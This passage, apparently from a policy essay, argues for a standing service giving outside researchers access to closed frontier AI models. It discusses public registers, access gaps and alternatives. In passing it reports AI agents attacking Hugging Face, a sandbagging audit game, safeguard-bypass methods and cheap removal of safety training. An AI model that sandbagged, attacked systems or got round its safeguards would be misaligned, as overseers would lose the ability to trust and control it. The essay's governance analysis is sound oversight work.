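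OpenSAFELY could also run the same analysis at two companies because the companies' records share standard codes. AI developers have no such shared codes. One developer's monitor may flag behavior as deception when another's does not, and the layers of two models don't correspond, so a study of four developers' models would be closer to four separate studies. Developers could agree on a common format for logs and incident reports, but researchers studying model internals could share only their procedures. OpenSAFELY is now helping to develop a version for schools' data, so its builders, at least, think the principles can work on other kinds of records.

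The risk with health records is what they reveal, but a model can also take harmful actions. OpenSAFELY's checkers look at results after the code has run, which would be too late if the code had let an agent get into another company's computers. An AI service would have to check some experiments before they ran and keep every agent off the internet.

The public log is the most troublesome part. OpenSAFELY's published code contains nothing about patients, but code for an experiment on Sol might contain test questions that OpenAI could train the next model on, or a working method of bypassing Sol's safeguards. OpenAI would learn what the group suspected even from a study's title.

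The register could deal with this by publishing in two stages. On the first day it would publish a hash of the plan and code, a short string that software computes from a file and that changes if the file does. Months later it would publish the files, except for dangerous parts, and readers could check that they matched the hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a similar public registry for the results of tests run in secure enclaves. A hash hides the code from the public, but a developer that runs the code on its own servers could still read it. To hide the code from the developer too, the service would need an enclave or a neutral operator. When Beers and Toner wrote, OpenMined was still developing a way for researchers to keep their code private.

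### Four premises

The argument for building such a service has four premises:

1. Urgent questions about closed frontier models will arise.
2. Outsiders will answer some of them better than the developer would alone.
3. Negotiating access after a question arises takes long enough to affect decisions.
4. Developers and outsiders can agree on safeguards beforehand.

If all four are true, it makes sense to settle access in advance, provided the cost isn't too high.

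The events of 2026 leave little doubt about the first premise. Bau argued in 2024 that most AI safety work tests for problems people can already anticipate, and that society also needs a way to respond to the ones they can't. Shared access would let a community of researchers study a new problem using tools they already knew. However, the most urgent task in an incident is usually to stop it, which only the developer can do. Outside researchers become useful a little later, when people need to know why the incident happened and whether the fix will work.

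One very good example supports the second premise. METR's investigators corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack, but they were unusually experienced. The auditors in the sandbagging game had deep access and still misjudged most of the models. If a service admitted 30 groups, some would publish mistakes, and journalists might report the most alarming one. Public code would help others find the mistakes, though perhaps not before they were reported in the press.

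The third premise is true for some outsiders and doubtful for others. METR lost little time in July, but groups without its connections could wait much longer. Mozilla cites work by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who found a "strong impression" that knowing people at OpenAI helped researchers get into its access programmes. They also found backlogs, partly because developers put few resources into selecting applicants. A delay affects decisions only if someone is waiting for the result, for example to decide whether to withdraw a model. Otherwise, a result in 95 days may be nearly as good as one in 30, as long as the developer has kept the model available.

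The fourth premise has some support. In the GPT-2 trial, a government body and a developer agreed on exactly which code would run, and each could veto it. Charnock and colleagues expect common standards to shorten negotiations. But people can prepare for the wrong obstacle. In a comment under *Model access for third-parties*, Cleo Nardo recalls expecting that poor security would keep outside groups from the best models. Anthropic then gave early access to its Mythos model to organisations that ran critical infrastructure, so a safety group with excellent security would still have been left out. Soon afterwards the obstacle seemed to be US citizenship. An agreement with a developer can't bind a government, but it could set out what happens to a study that a government interrupts.

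The argument is therefore strongest for capable groups without connections. A standing service would save METR a little time, but it might let a university group do the study when it otherwise couldn't.

### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Nardo's main argument is that outsiders could soon fall far behind. The post lists five possible causes, starting with the one Nardo expects to be most severe. Companies may never release their best models, or may release them months after their own staff start using them. Safeguards may block outsiders' work. Prices may be too high or usage limits too strict, and outsiders may be unable to fine-tune the models for their own tasks. Nardo expects the last three to matter less than the first two.

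A delay of a few months sounds tolerable, but its effect depends on how quickly AI's help with research is growing. Let $U(t)$ be how many times faster people work with the best model at time $t$, and let $\delta$ be the delay before outsiders get it. If $U$ grows exponentially at a steady rate $g$, the insiders' advantage is

$$\frac{U(t)}{U(t-\delta)}=e^{g\delta}$$

If the speed-up doubled every six months, a three-month delay would always leave outsiders working at about 71% of insiders' speed. That percentage would fall over time only if the speed-up grew faster than exponentially.

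Nardo relies on a forecast of that kind. It predicts that in June 2028 the newest model will speed up software research by 2.8 times, and a model three months older by perhaps 2 times. For February 2029 the figures are 84 and 9, so insiders would be about nine times as fast as outsiders. Nardo warns that these figures probably overstate the gap, because outsiders will often do work that AI speeds up less. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is consistent with the early part of such a forecast but provides very little evidence about the later part.

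Commenters on the post describe smaller existing gaps. One complained that the safeguards on Fable, Anthropic's public model, blocked anything related to the first stage of training, even for toy models, but another reported using about two million tokens on similar research without trouble. Apollo had no version of Fable without the restrictions on AI research, according to one comment, while METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards off.

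The commenters also argued over whether evaluators should say what access they have. A person at METR wasn't sure what its policy allowed them to share. Others suggested that evaluators might keep quiet because hackers could target an organisation known to have special access, or because other groups might pester the developer for the same terms. One commenter replied that developers can easily refuse such requests, and that evaluators shouldn't hold back from raising a problem with access. This reply is more convincing. A standing service would publish its terms, so its users wouldn't have to decide what they could reveal.

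This gap is mainly about using models to do research, so access for studying a model wouldn't close it. But a service could narrow it by giving approved groups the developer's best model as an assistant on the research server. Another commenter argued that developers will increasingly want systems that stay safe even if an employee turns against them. If developers build secure fine-tuning tools for that reason, offering the same tools to outsiders will cost them less.

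Nardo is less hopeful about solutions. *Third-party model access* (Nardo, 2026) lists a post from the next day titled "I can't think of great interventions for ensuring third-party model access".

### How the alternatives compare

The ratings for the standing service are predictions, since nobody runs one.

| | Speed | Depth | Independence | Breadth | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing service | Days, for approved groups | Internals and logs; training records if agreed | Good if others run the queue and the checks | Perhaps dozens of groups | High at first, lower for each study |
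| Embedded evaluators | Immediate | Can include staff and internal models | Limited, because the developer invites them | A few people | High per evaluator |
| Open-weight release | Immediate | All internals, no private records | Complete | Anyone | Low for the developer, but it can't undo the release |
| Government institutes | Fast for tests of abilities | Often deep, with safeguards off | Independent of the developer, exposed to politics | A few specialists | Public money |
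| Case-by-case contracts | Weeks or months | Whatever the parties agree | Limited | One group at a time | A new negotiation each time |

Open-weight release does best on most of these measures, and it would make much of the service unnecessary if models were harmless. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) opposes it for the most capable models because the developer loses control of the copies. The paper cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model is weak evidence about copies altered in this way.

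*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes allowing release when a developer has credible evidence that it can control the risks. Under such a policy, the models that raise the most urgent safety questions would usually stay closed.

Toh and Jain want strict limits on who may use frontier models, but they treat auditor access as a separate class that should exist for all but the least capable models. They want an independent body to set the criteria because developers' own ratings lack outside verification and legal thresholds are slow and coarse.

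Embedded evaluators can find out what to ask more easily than researchers using a remote service can. They can hear about a worrying record from a colleague, while remote researchers can search only what the developer has listed. But a service would let a second group rerun the first group's analysis, an independent check that six people inside a company can't provide for themselves. The two arrangements would work well together because METR's team at Anthropic could suggest which records the service should include, and outside groups could check METR's published findings.

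A government institute or a science funder could run the service. Mozilla describes a proposal by Longpre and colleagues to give several organisations their own keys to a model. Each organisation could admit researchers from its network and would be responsible for any misuse. This would reach more people than one central board, but careless admissions by one organisation could put the whole scheme at risk.

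Mozilla describes two models for the developer's right to refuse. Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford propose that a review board recommend projects and the developer make the final decision. Under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company can object only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The second model is much better for research that the developer would rather not see done. Mozilla also wants some researchers to have continuing access for monitoring, without a new proposal for every project.

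### Would it stand idle?

A service for emergencies could leave expensive computers idle in quiet periods. A model with a terabyte of weights needs about 16 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, so keeping one copy loaded would cost about $420,000 a year at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. A developer could instead keep older versions in storage, which costs very little, and load them when someone needs them.

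The computers probably wouldn't be idle for long, because researchers have plenty of routine work for them, such as repeating open-model experiments on closed models, checking probes in advance and practising on old incidents. OpenSAFELY has had too many limits on who could use it and for what. An AI service should keep some capacity free for emergencies and, from the start, let safety researchers use the rest for any question.

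A pilot would show whether the demand is real and how much of the developer's staff time the reviews take. One developer could give about ten groups six months of access to a model it has already replaced, since an older model contains fewer valuable secrets.

### Would it make developers look safer than they are?

A developer could advertise its openness to outside research while refusing the studies it feared, and this would be hard to judge from the results alone. In the Dailymotion trial, for example, the researchers reached a conclusion that was convenient for the company, which could have refused the question. Nothing suggests that it refused any others, but a reader of the result can't tell whether it did.

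The register should therefore list refused requests and the developer's reasons. It should also record the smallest effect each study could have detected, so that nobody mistakes a null result from a weak test for proof of safety.

Beers and Toner argue that AI companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. This argument is premature for frontier models, since the trial they cite used GPT-2. It would be much more convincing if a service were running on a frontier model, because a developer that refused a study would have to explain how that study differed from those it had allowed. They also want the law to support projects that companies would decline, and give the example of a proposed US act that would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National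 Science Foundation had vetted.

### Would it miss the question that matters?

Some important facts about a model's effects aren't on any developer's servers. OpenMined notes that a film service may recommend what someone watches before bed without knowing whether they slept badly afterwards. OpenAI may likewise know that Sol gave a user wrong medical advice but not whether the user became ill. OpenMined proposes combining data from several organisations in a secure enclave, where each can veto how others use its data. For medical advice, this could mean linking chatbot logs to patient records, which would need far stronger consent than either kind of data has now.

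The service could also miss a dangerous model that hasn't been released. A service limited to public models would have had no logs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agreement should therefore cover a model from the day the developer's own staff start relying on it, even if only a few outsiders may study it before release.
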